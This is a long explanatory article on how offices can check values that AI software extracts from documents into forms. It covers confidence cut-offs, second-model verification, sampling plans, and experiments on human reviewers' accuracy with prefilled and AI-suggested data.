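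This is difficult partly because errors cluster. If one value on a receipt is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too, so a thousand fields from a hundred receipts contain less information than a thousand fields from a thousand receipts. In Gurram's data, clustering roughly halved the effective sample size. Under the strictest guarantee, which treats each document as a unit to account for clustering, the system could accept only 6% of fields.

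However, when three people graded the values accepted under the practical method, they found only 1.3% wrong. The automatic marking had given a higher error rate because it was too harsh. An office that followed the strict guarantee would have sent 94% of fields to reviewers to guard against errors, most of which were correct values that the automatic marking had counted as wrong.

### How confident errors get through

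Even with a well-calibrated confidence score, some fields above the cut-off will be wrong. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 fields score above the cut-off and are accepted without review, and 0.5% of them are wrong. Reviewers check the other 1,000, of which 12% are wrong. If they notice 70% of those errors, they will fix 84 of the 120 and miss 36. The accepted fields contain another 45 errors, so more than half of the 81 remaining errors are in fields nobody reviewed.

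A badly chosen score makes this worse. The software may be 99.9% certain, and correct, that the payslip shows $1,240, but that number is still wrong in a field for monthly income. The software can be just as certain about an outdated address copied from an old record. In both cases, the score measures whether the software read the source correctly, but the office needs to know whether the entry on the form is right.

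A holdings report in *ExtractBench Pro* shows the same problem on a larger scale. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces the earlier tables in full. Software that misses the note would get 308 of 3,986 fields wrong, even if it copied every number correctly from the outdated tables. Kumar describes the same problem with a different cause, where a model confidently transcribes garbled text from a poor scan.

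Asking the same model again won't catch a mistake it makes every time, but it seems more useful for catching invented values. When Jensen and colleagues ran ChatGPT-4o twice, its two answers earned the same grade 98.2% of the time for information the source paper reported, but only 77.2% of the time for information it didn't report. If the two answers differ, a reviewer therefore has good reason to check whether the document contains the value at all.

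### Rules and second readings

An office can also flag fields without using the model's confidence, for example by comparing them with each other. If a payslip is the thirteenth of the year and shows gross pay of $1,240, the total for the year to date should be about $16,120. If the software misread the pay as $1,740, the expected total would be $22,620, and the office would send the payslip to a person because the totals didn't match. A raise or a week of overtime would trigger the same rule, so some checks would find no error. The rule also can't catch an error that fits everything else on the form.

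It is also useful to flag for review any value that the software can't find in the source document. In Gurram's receipts, values the software found were right about 35 percentage points more often than values it couldn't find. A short value such as "2" may appear in many places on a receipt by coincidence, so Gurram divides the strength of the match by the number of places that match equally well.

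A second model can check a value against the source document. *Automatic Detection of Data Entry Errors* (Lepoint, Mansur and colleagues, 2025) describes DocuBot, a system built at Amazon to check what analysts had typed in from pricing agreements. DocuBot turns each entry into a question, such as whether the agreement runs from 1 January to 31 December 2025. A language model reads the agreement and answers yes or no, and DocuBot refers the entry to a person unless the answer is yes.

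The researchers, who presented their results in April 2025, tested DocuBot on 168 entries from 50 expired agreements. They ran it first on the correct entries, then again after altering one value in each, such as a date or an amount. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. DocuBot caught 167 of the 168 altered entries and raised no false alarms on the correct ones. The model was evidently much better at confirming values than at producing them, since it got only 120 of the 168 entries right when the researchers asked it to extract them itself.

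The result depends heavily on the set-up. For 77 of the errors that DocuBot caught, one of the three answers was wrong, so a single answer would have caught only about 84% of all the errors. When the researchers removed the worked examples and reasoning from the instructions, detection fell to 58%. There were no false alarms in 168 tries, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. Among 10,000 values of which 1% are wrong, that would mean up to 175 false alarms alongside 99 real errors. Even then, people would check fewer than 300 values instead of 10,000.

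A more serious limitation is that the researchers planted errors at random, while software tends to make errors for a reason. If an AI misapplies a rule when filling in a form, a similar AI checking the form may make the same mistake. *ExtractBench* used systems from different families to build its answer key because related systems share mistakes.

Different systems seem to fail on different documents. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Claude Opus 5.5 made at least one mistake in 39 documents, and in 23 of those either GPT-6 Astra or LlamaExtract made none. Comparing the outputs would have revealed a mismatch in all 23. The other 16 are harder to judge because all three systems made mistakes, and some of those mistakes may have matched.

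A second reading by the same model can still be useful if the question changes. Kumar had GPT-4o look for each field in turn, and separately list whatever values stood out in the document. The field-by-field reading tends to produce values for absent fields, while the open-ended one tends to miss values that don't stand out. Adding the second reading reduced the error rate among accepted fields by 34%, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Asking the same question five times was barely better than using the probabilities from a single answer.

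### How many fields to sample

Reviewing a random sample does not require confidence scores. If 1% of values are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n values contains no error is 0.99 to the power n. An office must therefore sample 299 values to have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

Reviewers also have to notice the error. If they notice only 70% of errors, each field has a 0.7% chance of producing a noticed error, and the office needs to check about 427 fields. Dividing 3 by the rate of noticed errors gives approximately the same number. The sample size barely depends on how many fields the agency handles, so 427 works about as well for a hundred thousand fields as for a million.

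Finding an error is much easier than measuring the error rate accurately. If reviewers notice 3 errors in 427 values, the best estimate of the error rate is about 1%, after allowing for errors they miss, but any rate from about 0.2% to 2.9% would be consistent with the result. A field isn't worth checking at the low end of that range and clearly is at the high end, so an office near its break-even point needs a larger sample.

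Checking every field on 40 forms is convenient, but the sample is less informative than its size suggests if errors cluster, as when one bad photograph spoils half a form. With errors as clustered as those on Gurram's receipts, an office would need to check roughly twice as many fields. It could instead draw one field from each of 427 forms, but the reviewer would then have to open 427 documents.

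Checking a random sample doesn't correct the errors outside it, so its value depends on what the office does with the results, such as repairing the software or starting to check a field it had been accepting without review.

A very small sample is enough to catch large, sudden failures. In the earlier example, a software update raised the error rate to 40% for a day. Reviewers who notice 70% of errors have a 95% chance of finding at least one that day if they check ten fields, which costs the office a dollar a day.

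### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch of parts, and an office can use it for a batch of forms. The office checks a fixed number of randomly chosen fields and accepts the batch if it finds no more than a set number of errors. Otherwise it checks every field in the batch. The table shows how often an office would accept a large batch if it sampled 300 fields and allowed at most two errors.

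| True error rate | Chance of acceptance if reviewers notice every error | If they notice 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 99% |
| 1% | 42% | 65% |
| 2% | 6% | 21% |

When reviewers miss errors, the plan passes more bad batches than intended. An office that expects to catch 94% of batches with a 2% error rate will actually catch 79%. It can compensate with a larger sample or a lower error limit, but only if it knows roughly what share of errors its reviewers detect.

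Acceptance sampling also works only if some batches are worse than others. If the software is wrong 1% of the time on every form and the errors are independent, a sample doesn't help predict the errors in the rest of its batch, and the office accepts or rejects batches by luck. The all-or-none rule then applies again, and the office should check either every batch or none. Sampling is useful when one clinic sends blurred photographs and another sends clean PDFs, or when a new version of a form causes more errors. An office should therefore group forms by source and date, so that errors with the same cause are concentrated in the same batch.

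Accepting a batch gives little information about any single field in it, so the method is a poor fit for fields where one error can do great harm. A wrong allergy entry can harm a patient even if the other 300 entries in the batch are right.

### Why exception review needs a random sample

Exception review sends people unusual fields by design, so the error rate in those fields can't show how often the accepted fields are wrong. Reviewers could work on flagged fields for years without seeing an error the AI made with high confidence. To estimate the error rate in accepted fields, the office has to check a random sample of them.

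In the earlier example, 45 of 9,000 accepted values were wrong. Reviewers checking a random sample of about 855 of the 9,000 would have a 95% chance of noticing at least one error, at a cost of about $86. If that error were a two-week payslip entered as a month's pay, the office could add a rule and search the other accepted values for the same mistake.

The sample also provides the correct answers needed to recalibrate the scores. When Kumar moved the scoring system from invoices to receipts without retraining, it still ranked fields fairly well, and recalibrating on the receipts then cut the calibration error by 89%. Gurram found that the field grouping that worked best for Claude Sonnet 5 lost its advantage when other models read the same receipts. A new model or kind of document therefore needs a fresh sample.

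When errors are expensive, the required sample becomes impractically large. If an error in a field costs $50, the cut-off is about 99.7%, so less than 0.29% of the accepted values should be wrong. To support that with 95% confidence, reviewers who notice 70% of errors would have to spend $150 checking about 1,500 accepted values and find nothing wrong. If an error costs $10,000, the same rule gives a cut-off of about 99.9986%, and reviewers would have to check about 300,000 values and find nothing wrong. Few offices handle that many allergy entries, so most can't show that a high score is a good enough reason to leave one unchecked.

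## Experiments on checking typed and prefilled data

The worked examples assume a 70% detection rate, but researchers have measured how well people check entries, starting long before software could read a payslip. Psychologists and data managers compared ways of catching the mistakes clerks made when typing paper records into computers. Later, economists and accountants gave people tax returns with some figures already filled in, including wrong ones. None of these experiments involved AI, so they show how people check when trust or distrust of AI is not a factor.

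### Typing twice or checking by eye

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of three methods for entering data from 30 paper sheets. One group typed the data once. Another typed it once and compared the screen with the paper (visual checking). The third typed everything twice so that the computer could find mismatches (double entry). Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more) and was not significantly better than typing once.

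The ratio is so large partly because double entry leaves almost no errors. *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), a smaller study from Barchard's lab, reports absolute numbers. The researchers gave 38 students 680 entries that had already been typed, including deliberate errors. Students who typed the data again left 0.47 entries wrong on average, while those who compared by eye left 12.42, a ratio of about 26 (the abstract gives 14, which doesn't match the reported averages).

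The visual checkers' data were still 98.2% correct. If errors were independent, about 18% of forms with 11 fields would contain at least one error, compared with fewer than 1% after double entry.

Only seven students in the same study checked the screen while the experimenter read the paper copy aloud. They left an average of 1.14 entries wrong, nearly matching double entry. The result didn't hold up in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), which tested 412 students. Double entry was substantially more accurate than every other method, and reading aloud with a partner was often much worse than reading aloud alone. Reading aloud alone was faster than double entry but beat visual checking for only one type of data.

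These were students looking for planted errors, but *A comparison of error detection rates* (2003) reports a test on real work at Japan's kidney transplant registry. Operators typed 560 forms containing 104,720 fields and got 358 (0.34%) wrong. The researchers then compared double entry with reading aloud, in which one operator read out the typed data and another followed along on the original form. They tried both methods with the operator who had first typed the form and with a different one.

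| Who did the check | Errors found by double entry | Errors found by reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| A different operator | 88.3% | 59.5% |
| The same operator | 69.0% | 39.9% |

If comparing a form with its source works about as well as reading aloud did here, the assumed 70% detection rate for a quick look is optimistic. In the worked example with a 2% error rate, the quick look broke even when each error cost about $11. That figure rises to $14 at a detection rate of 60% and $32 at 40%, because the reviewer catches fewer errors but still makes just as many correct values wrong.

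Double entry took 74.8 hours at the registry, 29% longer than reading aloud, which took 57.9 hours. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), another study of the same four methods, cites three studies in which double entry was slower and one in which it was faster.

Double entry may work only because people spend longer on it. *Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016) found a weak correlation between time and accuracy among 154 students using the four methods, and it was not statistically significant (r = 0.14). The least accurate students had spent very little time, but many others fixed every error, so extra time could not have improved their accuracy. The analysis also pooled all four methods, so even a strong correlation could have arisen because the slower methods were better, rather than because looking for longer helps.

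### Why a second typing catches more

The main reason is probably that a lapse in attention is less likely to hide an error when someone retypes the data than when she checks it by eye. A reviewer who loses focus while comparing two numbers misses the error, and nothing on the screen changes. A typist who loses focus is likely to type something different from the first entry, which the software flags, so her lapse usually just takes time to correct. Johnson and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the computer draws attention to mismatches while a visual checker has to find them without help.

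A second typist also has to read the document for herself, without first seeing the value on the screen. Someone who has just seen $1,740 there may well read a smudged 2 on the payslip as a 7.

Double entry works only as far as the two entries are independent. If the registry's operators had made their mistakes independently, a second operator would have gone wrong on only about 1 in 290 of the fields that the first got wrong, and double entry would have caught nearly every error. With a different operator, it actually missed about one in nine. Some handwriting probably misled both people. When the same operator typed the form again, double entry missed nearly a third of errors, presumably because a person who misreads a digit once tends to misread it again. Even so, operators who retyped their own work caught more errors than a different operator did by reading aloud.

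Double entry can also go wrong after the software has found a mismatch. Barchard and colleagues found that whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the paper. Sometimes this introduced an error into correct data (overcorrection). The researchers suggest having a new person settle the mismatches. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a systematic review, defines double entry as two people typing the data and a third resolving any differences.

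On an AI-filled form, the software makes the first entry. A caseworker could make the second by typing the value from the payslip before seeing the software's answer. This loses the time prefilling was meant to save, so it makes sense only for a few fields, such as a bank account number.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on what people do with the data. In Barchard and Pace's experiment, 66% of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing. Some values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, found that double entry reduced errors but had little effect on how the researchers rated the drug. A trial averages over many patients, so a few wrong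 entries may barely change the result, but there is no such averaging to offset a wrong income on a household's own application.

### A tax return with a wrong figure in it

Checking a prefilled tax return is much like reviewing an AI-filled form. In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017) tested what people do when a prefilled figure is wrong. In early 2015, 554 working adults in the UK completed an online tax return for an imaginary taxpayer.

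Each participant saw a profile listing two payments for self-employed work, 25,200 and 27,100 units of play money, along with rent and expenses. The form had four fields, and only self-employment income was ever prefilled. The correct entry for that field was the sum of the two payments, 52,300. Participants received 50 pence for every 1,000 units the imaginary taxpayer had left after tax and fines, and earned about £30 on average. The tax rate was 40%. The chance of an audit was never above 10% and the fine was only half the unpaid tax, so cheating raised expected earnings.

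Fonseca and Grimshaw randomly assigned participants to seven versions of the form. The last column gives the average amount participants declared as liable for tax.

| Prefilled self-employment income | Extra step or message | Average declared |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58,629 |
| Correct | None | 61,936 |
| Too high: one payment counted twice | None | 67,711 |
| Too low: one payment missing | None | 49,456 |
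| Too low | Tick a box to unlock the field, and again to confirm a change | 44,547 |
| Too low | Message always on screen | 52,190 |
| Too low | Same message, only if the entry was below 40,000 | 55,660 |

When the form was prefilled with the correct self-employment income, 99% of participants reported it correctly, compared with 75% on the blank form. Participants could still cheat in the other fields, so the share whose whole return was honest rose only from about two-thirds to 73%, which was not a significant change. Prefilling saved no measurable time.

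When the prefilled figure was too high, 40% of participants (35 people) declared too much, and 28 of them had left the figure unchanged. They had the correct payments in the profile, and the form listed the payments in its total, one of them twice. Accepting the mistake added a little over £5 to their tax bill, and the instructions made clear that declaring too much could not raise their pay.

Those 28 were about a third of everyone who received that version, so at most about two-thirds of participants corrected the figure. That is close to the 70% in the worked examples, although here each person had money at stake and only one short form to check.

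When the prefilled figure was too low, 43 people declared too little, and 27 of them had left the figure unchanged. These 27 cases are much harder to interpret than those where the figure was too high, because the participants might have overlooked the missing payment or might have noticed it and chosen to benefit. Twelve of the 27 had also cheated elsewhere on the form, so they were probably not just careless. The other 15 were honest in every other field, but some of them may also have noticed the mistake and said nothing.

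The version with the high figure is the better test of checking because participants gained nothing by leaving the mistake in place. It still can't distinguish participants who overlooked the extra payment from any who noticed it but assumed that the tax authority knew better, or worried that a lower figure would trigger an audit. A caseworker reviewing a form might accept a wrong value for similar reasons.

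The correct version also gives a rough estimate of overcorrection, since about 1% of participants replaced a right value with a wrong one. With about 80 people per version, that is probably one person, who may have been cheating. This is far too little evidence to set an office's overcorrection rate.

### Tick-boxes and messages

Fonseca and Grimshaw tried to make people more careful by adding a step. They locked the low figure, so that participants had to tick a box before they could edit it and tick it again to confirm the change. Fewer people filed an honest return than with the unlocked low figure, and the average amount declared fell by about 10%, though both differences only just reached statistical significance. The box made the wrong value harder to correct but added no work for anyone who accepted it. Honest participants needed nearly a minute longer, on a task with a median time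 of about two and a half minutes.

The fixed message told participants that most people in their position entered more than 40,000, that lower values were more likely to be audited, and that they had to tick a box to proceed. It had no significant effect on the share of honest returns or the amount declared. Honest participants took over 90 seconds longer, so under the earlier cost rule, the message added time to the check without improving its detection rate.

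The same message worked better when it appeared only after someone entered less than 40,000. The average amount declared was 13% higher than with the low figure and no message, and was no longer significantly different from the average with the blank form. But the share of honest returns did not rise significantly. The message seems to have led people to cheat by smaller amounts, and it isn't clear that it helped anyone notice the missing payment.

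These results are weak evidence that triggered warnings work better than fixed ones, because Fonseca and Grimshaw compared the amounts declared under each message with the unprompted form, not with each other, and the averages for the two messages differed by only about 3,500 units. The warning also threatened an audit, which a caseworker checking someone else's income has less reason to fear. The researchers could set the trigger at 40,000 because they knew the right answer was 52,300. A real office would need some other sign that a value is suspicious, such as a year-to-date total that doesn't fit.

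### Errors that people would like to keep

*Tax Reporting Behavior* (Bruner, Jones and colleagues, 2015) also studied errors in both directions. In its experiment, 383 students filed tax returns over 20 rounds. Some received forms with a prefilled deduction (an amount that reduces the tax owed) that had a 25% chance of being wrong. The students knew the right amount, and the instructions said that changing the prefilled amount would not affect their chance of a full audit.

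On blank forms, students claimed an average of 111% of the deduction they were allowed. They claimed 138% when the prefilled deduction was too high, which lowered their tax, and 96% when it was too low. This suggests people are more likely to correct errors that cost them money. But these averages don't show how many students made a correction. An average of 96% could mean that nearly everyone restored the right figure, or that some accepted the low one while others claimed too much.

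The wrong deduction also affected how students reported their income. When the deduction was too high, they underpaid by about 81 lab dollars (11 US cents) more per round than on a blank form. Most of the increase came from income that the tax authority had no record of and hadn't prefilled. Students may have taken the mistake as a sign that the authority knew little, though the experiment didn't test their reasons.

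Bruner and colleagues conclude that a tax agency that prefills returns should err towards overstating what people owe. That might protect revenue, but in Fonseca and Grimshaw's experiment, nearly a third of the people who received an inflated figure accepted it and declared too much. An agency that followed this advice would collect too much tax from some people because they hadn't checked carefully.

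A prefilled form can also be wrong because something is missing. Doxey, Lawson and Stinson (2021), in *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*, ran two online experiments on income that no employer reports, such as cash tips, with more than 1,000 people according to Ferlazzo (2021), in *Bucknell’s Lawson Studies Benefits of Prefilled Federal Tax Returns*. Compliance was lower than when people completed the return themselves if the prefilled return left the tips out, and higher if it included an estimate of them. Kotakorpi and Laamanen, in *Prefilled Income Tax Returns and Tax Compliance*, similarly found in Finnish tax records that people with partly prefilled returns reported less of the income they had to add themselves.

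Lawson explained the result to Ferlazzo as omission bias: "People might not be inclined to lie, but they might not correct a lie." Leaving a gap in a form that someone else filled in hardly feels like an act, unlike typing a false income. The same could happen on a benefits application if the software misses a client's second job. The client is most likely to know about the job, but she may lose money by mentioning it. An office that relies on clients to check their own forms should therefore find another way to catch errors that favor them. It should also recheck for errors that hurt them, because people often leave a figure alone even when they have a reason to correct it.

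### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments gave people plenty of errors to find, or only one short form to check. An office reviewer may check hundreds of correct values before reaching a wrong one. Research on visual search, in which people look for a particular object in a cluttered picture, suggests that the rarity of errors greatly affects how often people miss them.

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

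One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing learn to stop looking sooner. Another is that they start to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, which also leads them to raise fewer false alarms. Some misses are just hasty responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that much of the effect disappeared when people could take back an answer they had just given. Reviewers who can return to a field before submitting a form may therefore show less of the effect than people doing a search in which the first answer is final.

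The luggage percentages can't be assumed to apply to forms, because comparing a number with a payslip is a different task from searching a suitcase. But if the effect is similar, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors at work than in studies with many planted errors. Suppose reviewers in a study catch 93% of errors when half the fields are wrong, and an office then uses the same check on 10,000 fields, of which 1% are wrong. The office would expect to miss 7 of the 100 errors, but if detection falls to 70%, it will miss 30.

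Checking may still be worthwhile. At ten cents per field, and ignoring overcorrection, the loss per error at which checking breaks even rises only from about $11 to $14. The lower detection rate matters far more to an office that has promised to keep errors below a fixed limit, because it is left with more than four times as many errors as it planned for.

The experiments on typed and prefilled data differ in how often checkers encountered errors. In Bruner's experiment, a quarter of the prefilled deductions were wrong, so students had good reason to look every time. In Johnson's, 1.8% of entries were still wrong after visual checking, so the starting rate was probably higher. Fonseca and Grimshaw's participants completed only one paid return, so they had no time to get used to finding no errors. The transplant registry comes closest to office conditions, with real errors in about 1 of every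 290 fields.

When errors are rare, double entry should lose less accuracy than checks that rely on a person to spot them, because the typist retypes every value and software compares the two entries. The registry's 88.3% detection rate is consistent with this, but nobody there varied the error rate to test it.

Rare errors also make studies expensive, which helps explain why researchers plant so many. If 1% of fields are wrong, measuring a detection rate on 100 errors means having reviewers check 10,000 fields, which costs about $1,000 at ten cents each. If half the fields are wrong, it takes only 200 fields and $20. An office that tests its own reviewers faces the same choice, but it can hide a few planted errors in work they would be checking anyway, as long as it removes any they miss before the forms take effect.

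## Experiments on checking values proposed by AI

People may check a value differently when they believe an AI produced it, since some trust software and others expect it to fail. Beck and colleagues paid 2,784 US residents to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report, the rules for a valid figure, and one figure that supposedly came from an AI, such as the company's 2020 emissions from purchased electricity. Participants had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect.

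The researchers wrote the figures by hand, without using an AI, and imitated mistakes that language models had made on similar tables, so they knew which figures were wrong and why. Each participant checked ten tables. The first three tested first impressions, and the scores come from the other seven, where four of the figures were wrong.

| What was wrong with the figure | A similar mistake on a payslip | Share caught |
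|---|---|---|
| A digit | $1,240 entered as $1,740 | 82% |
| It came from the wrong cell of the table | The year-to-date total entered as this period's pay | About 77% |
| It broke the rules for what the figure should cover | Two weeks' pay entered as monthly income | 31% |

These percentages come from the 2025 preprint. Beck and colleagues published the final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. Its abstract gives the same design and main findings but no rates by type of error.

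The 70% detection rate in the worked examples is therefore a little low for misread digits and much too high for misapplied rules. With a 2% error rate and reviewers who wrongly change 0.5% of correct values, the ten-second look breaks even when each error costs about $9 if the errors are misread digits, or about $77 if they are misapplied rules. If the software misapplies the rule in fewer than about 1.6% of fields, the look does more harm than good no matter how much each error costs.

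People also rejected correct figures that they didn't understand. Companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and one table required participants to know the difference. The figure was right, but only 21% of participants handled it correctly, and the rest overcorrected. An experienced caseworker would probably do better on both counts, because she knows the rules for income far better than an online worker knows emissions accounting. A new caseworker, or a client checking her own form, may not do better.

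### Attitudes, bonuses and the effort of correcting

Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI and automation a week earlier. The more skeptical half caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more of the right ones. Attitude predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age or sex. The people who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those favorable to AI.

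This doesn't mean that an office should choose skeptics as reviewers, because a skeptic who did better in the experiment could easily do worse in an office where few values are wrong. In the experiment, 57% of the scored figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would have been more accurate than accepting everything. On 10,000 form fields with a 2% error rate, a reviewer who catches five percentage points more of the errors fixes 10 extra values, but if she also spoils one percentage point more of the right values, she adds 98 errors.

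The same arithmetic changes how another result should be interpreted. Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as incorrect, both wrong and right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

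Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in corrections to people avoiding an answer that brings more work. They suggest having one group judge the values and another correct them if the extra work discourages reviewers too much, although an office would then have to pay for a second person to open the document. Having the same person do both may also have a benefit, because someone who suspects a figure and has to find the right one may discover that the original was correct. This could explain part of the fall in overcorrection, but the experiment can't distinguish it from simple avoidance.

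In an office where nearly all values are right, making rejection effortless to catch more mistakes could increase the total number of mistakes. However, the tick-box on the British tax form added effort to corrections and did not improve accuracy, though participants in that experiment could gain by leaving the figure wrong.

Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. They were not clearly more accurate than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. More effort would not have helped much with the rule about electricity, because participants who didn't know the rule couldn't have applied it by looking longer.

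Participants spent about as long on screens with incorrect figures as on those with correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so reviewing times could not have been used to locate the errors. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, people who took longer on the whole task were more accurate and caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

First impressions had no measurable effect either. Some participants saw correct figures for the first three tables and others saw wrong ones, but both groups performed similarly on the remaining seven. Three tables may be too few to affect trust, whereas a caseworker who has accepted several hundred correct values in a row has had much more time to form a view of the software.

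### When the reviewer is an expert

A wrong suggestion can mislead even professionals, although expertise helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, a supposed AI system suggested a category on the standard reporting scale. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

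| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the ratings wrong. An office that judged its reviewers on ordinary cases, where the suggestion is usually right, would have seen little reason to prefer the experts.

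The problem is probably smaller for most form fields than these rates suggest. A radiologist has to judge how suspicious an image looks because the image contains no written answer, but a reviewer who doubts a gross pay figure can look at the payslip. Reading an image is more like filling in a field that requires judgment, such as whether a client's irregular earnings count as self-employment.

Reviewers also have to supply their own knowledge when they check text drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and found that primary care physicians often sent the replies without fixing the errors. A draft that reads well gives a doctor no obvious place to stop and check, unlike a form, where each value has its own box.

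The software in most of these experiments was wrong far more often than an office would tolerate. Hyperscience, which sells document-processing software, tested prefilled transcription with half of the prefilled values wrong. If the low-prevalence effect applies to forms, a test like this will overstate how often people catch errors at work. People may also stop trusting a system that is wrong half the time and so check it more carefully than they would check good software.

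### AI help for court reviewers

A fairer test of whether AI helps compares people who have it with people who don't. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 66 Stanford law students, using real debt cases from Los Angeles.

When a company sues someone over a debt and gets no response, it can ask the court for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases respond, so the court is often the only one that checks the company's papers. Court staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

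The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. At least three law students checked each case against guidelines that the team had written with court staff, and the researchers used the majority answer. Major defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late, appeared in 4% of the cases, while 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had major defects. People had reviewed all of these requests without AI, so unaided human review is a weak baseline for comparison.

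For the trial, the researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that recommends whether to find each requirement satisfied and cites passages from the case file. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% (5.3 percentage points) more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. With the assistant, the seven requirements in the study would therefore take a little over four minutes per case, close to the time the court's attorneys have.

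Each group made 1,428 decisions, seven for each of 204 case reviews, so readers can calculate the number of wrong decisions from the reported rates.

| Who decided | Defects missed | False alarms | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 22 | 145 | 167 |
| Students with the assistant | 14 | 77 | 91 |
| The assistant alone | – | – | 106 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Unaided students often rejected a document that was in order, perhaps because they had not found the page that proved it. The assistant found the page for them. But the court's own staff have the opposite problem and reject almost nothing, so finding more defects would help them most. The evidence that the assistant helps with this is weaker, with 14 defects missed instead of 22.

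The results for the requirement about the debtor's address show that accuracy can rise even when reviewers find no more defects. Students with the assistant were right in 92% of reviews, compared with 85% for those without it. But they found 12 of the 19 defects, one fewer than the unaided students. Their accuracy was higher only because they raised fewer false alarms, 9 compared with 25.

Some students also relied on the assistant when they shouldn't have. For each requirement, the researchers looked at the cases where the assistant was wrong and counted how many each group got right. Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but they tended to do slightly worse on these cases than unaided students, because its wrong recommendations had led a few people to abandon the right answer. The gains from its correct recommendations were larger than these losses.

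A wrong default judgment can cost someone part of their wages, so the stakes are much higher than in most forms, and a court would need a person to make the decision even if the AI were more accurate. The result about searching applies more readily to low-stakes forms. The average case file has about 55 pages, and the assistant improved accuracy most on requirements where students had to search those pages for a particular fact. When students had to compare the amounts in two known documents, the assistant saved time but hardly improved accuracy. A caseworker checking a single payslip has little to search, so she can expect less help than one checking six months of bank statements.

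The students in the trial were new to the work and used the assistant for only one evening-length session, so the trial can't show whether they would have grown more trusting or more careful over months. Both groups also worked through an explicit checklist, which isn't part of the court's standard procedure and may have improved their accuracy. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court itself.

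### Copying data from medical records and papers

Building medical databases is closer to form-filling, since researchers read documents and enter values in fixed fields. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026), Neuse, Janssen and colleagues had three doctors in training and a medical student collect data on patients at a New York hospital system. Each reviewed 20 patients, half by reading the records and half by checking values that the language model MedGemma 3 had extracted.

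Accuracy rose from 68% to 89%, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. The model helped most with facts scattered across several notes, which fits the result from the court. Patients in the sample had a median of 279 notes. Entering the date of diagnosis took about a minute by hand and 13 seconds with the model, but the time for smoking history, which is easy to find, did not differ significantly.

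It is harder to tell what the reviewers contributed. In a separate test, the model alone averaged about 92% accuracy on nine fields. It found no values for three other fields, which were counted as zero and lowered its overall average to 69.3%. The combination looks much better than either part when compared using that lower average. The fields also differed from those in the trial with reviewers, so the trial can't show whether checking made the model's values better or worse.

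The screen also gave reviewers no direct way to add a value that the model had missed. On an application for food assistance, a similar screen would let a caseworker correct the pay from a client's first job but not enter a second job that the model had missed.

One experienced clinician decided the correct answers, so they are uncertain. Neuse and colleagues compared them with independent reviewers' answers in cases where the reviewers agreed. They report an 81% match in one place but say elsewhere that manual reviewers who agreed always matched the clinician. An accuracy of 89% is close to the point where some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the clinician's answers.

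In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI answers help people extract data from published trials. The answers came from LEADS, a small language model they trained on medical reviews and trial records. Two researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks, half with the model's answers in front of them. Accuracy was 85% with the answers and 80% without, and the average time fell from 113.9 seconds to 83.3.

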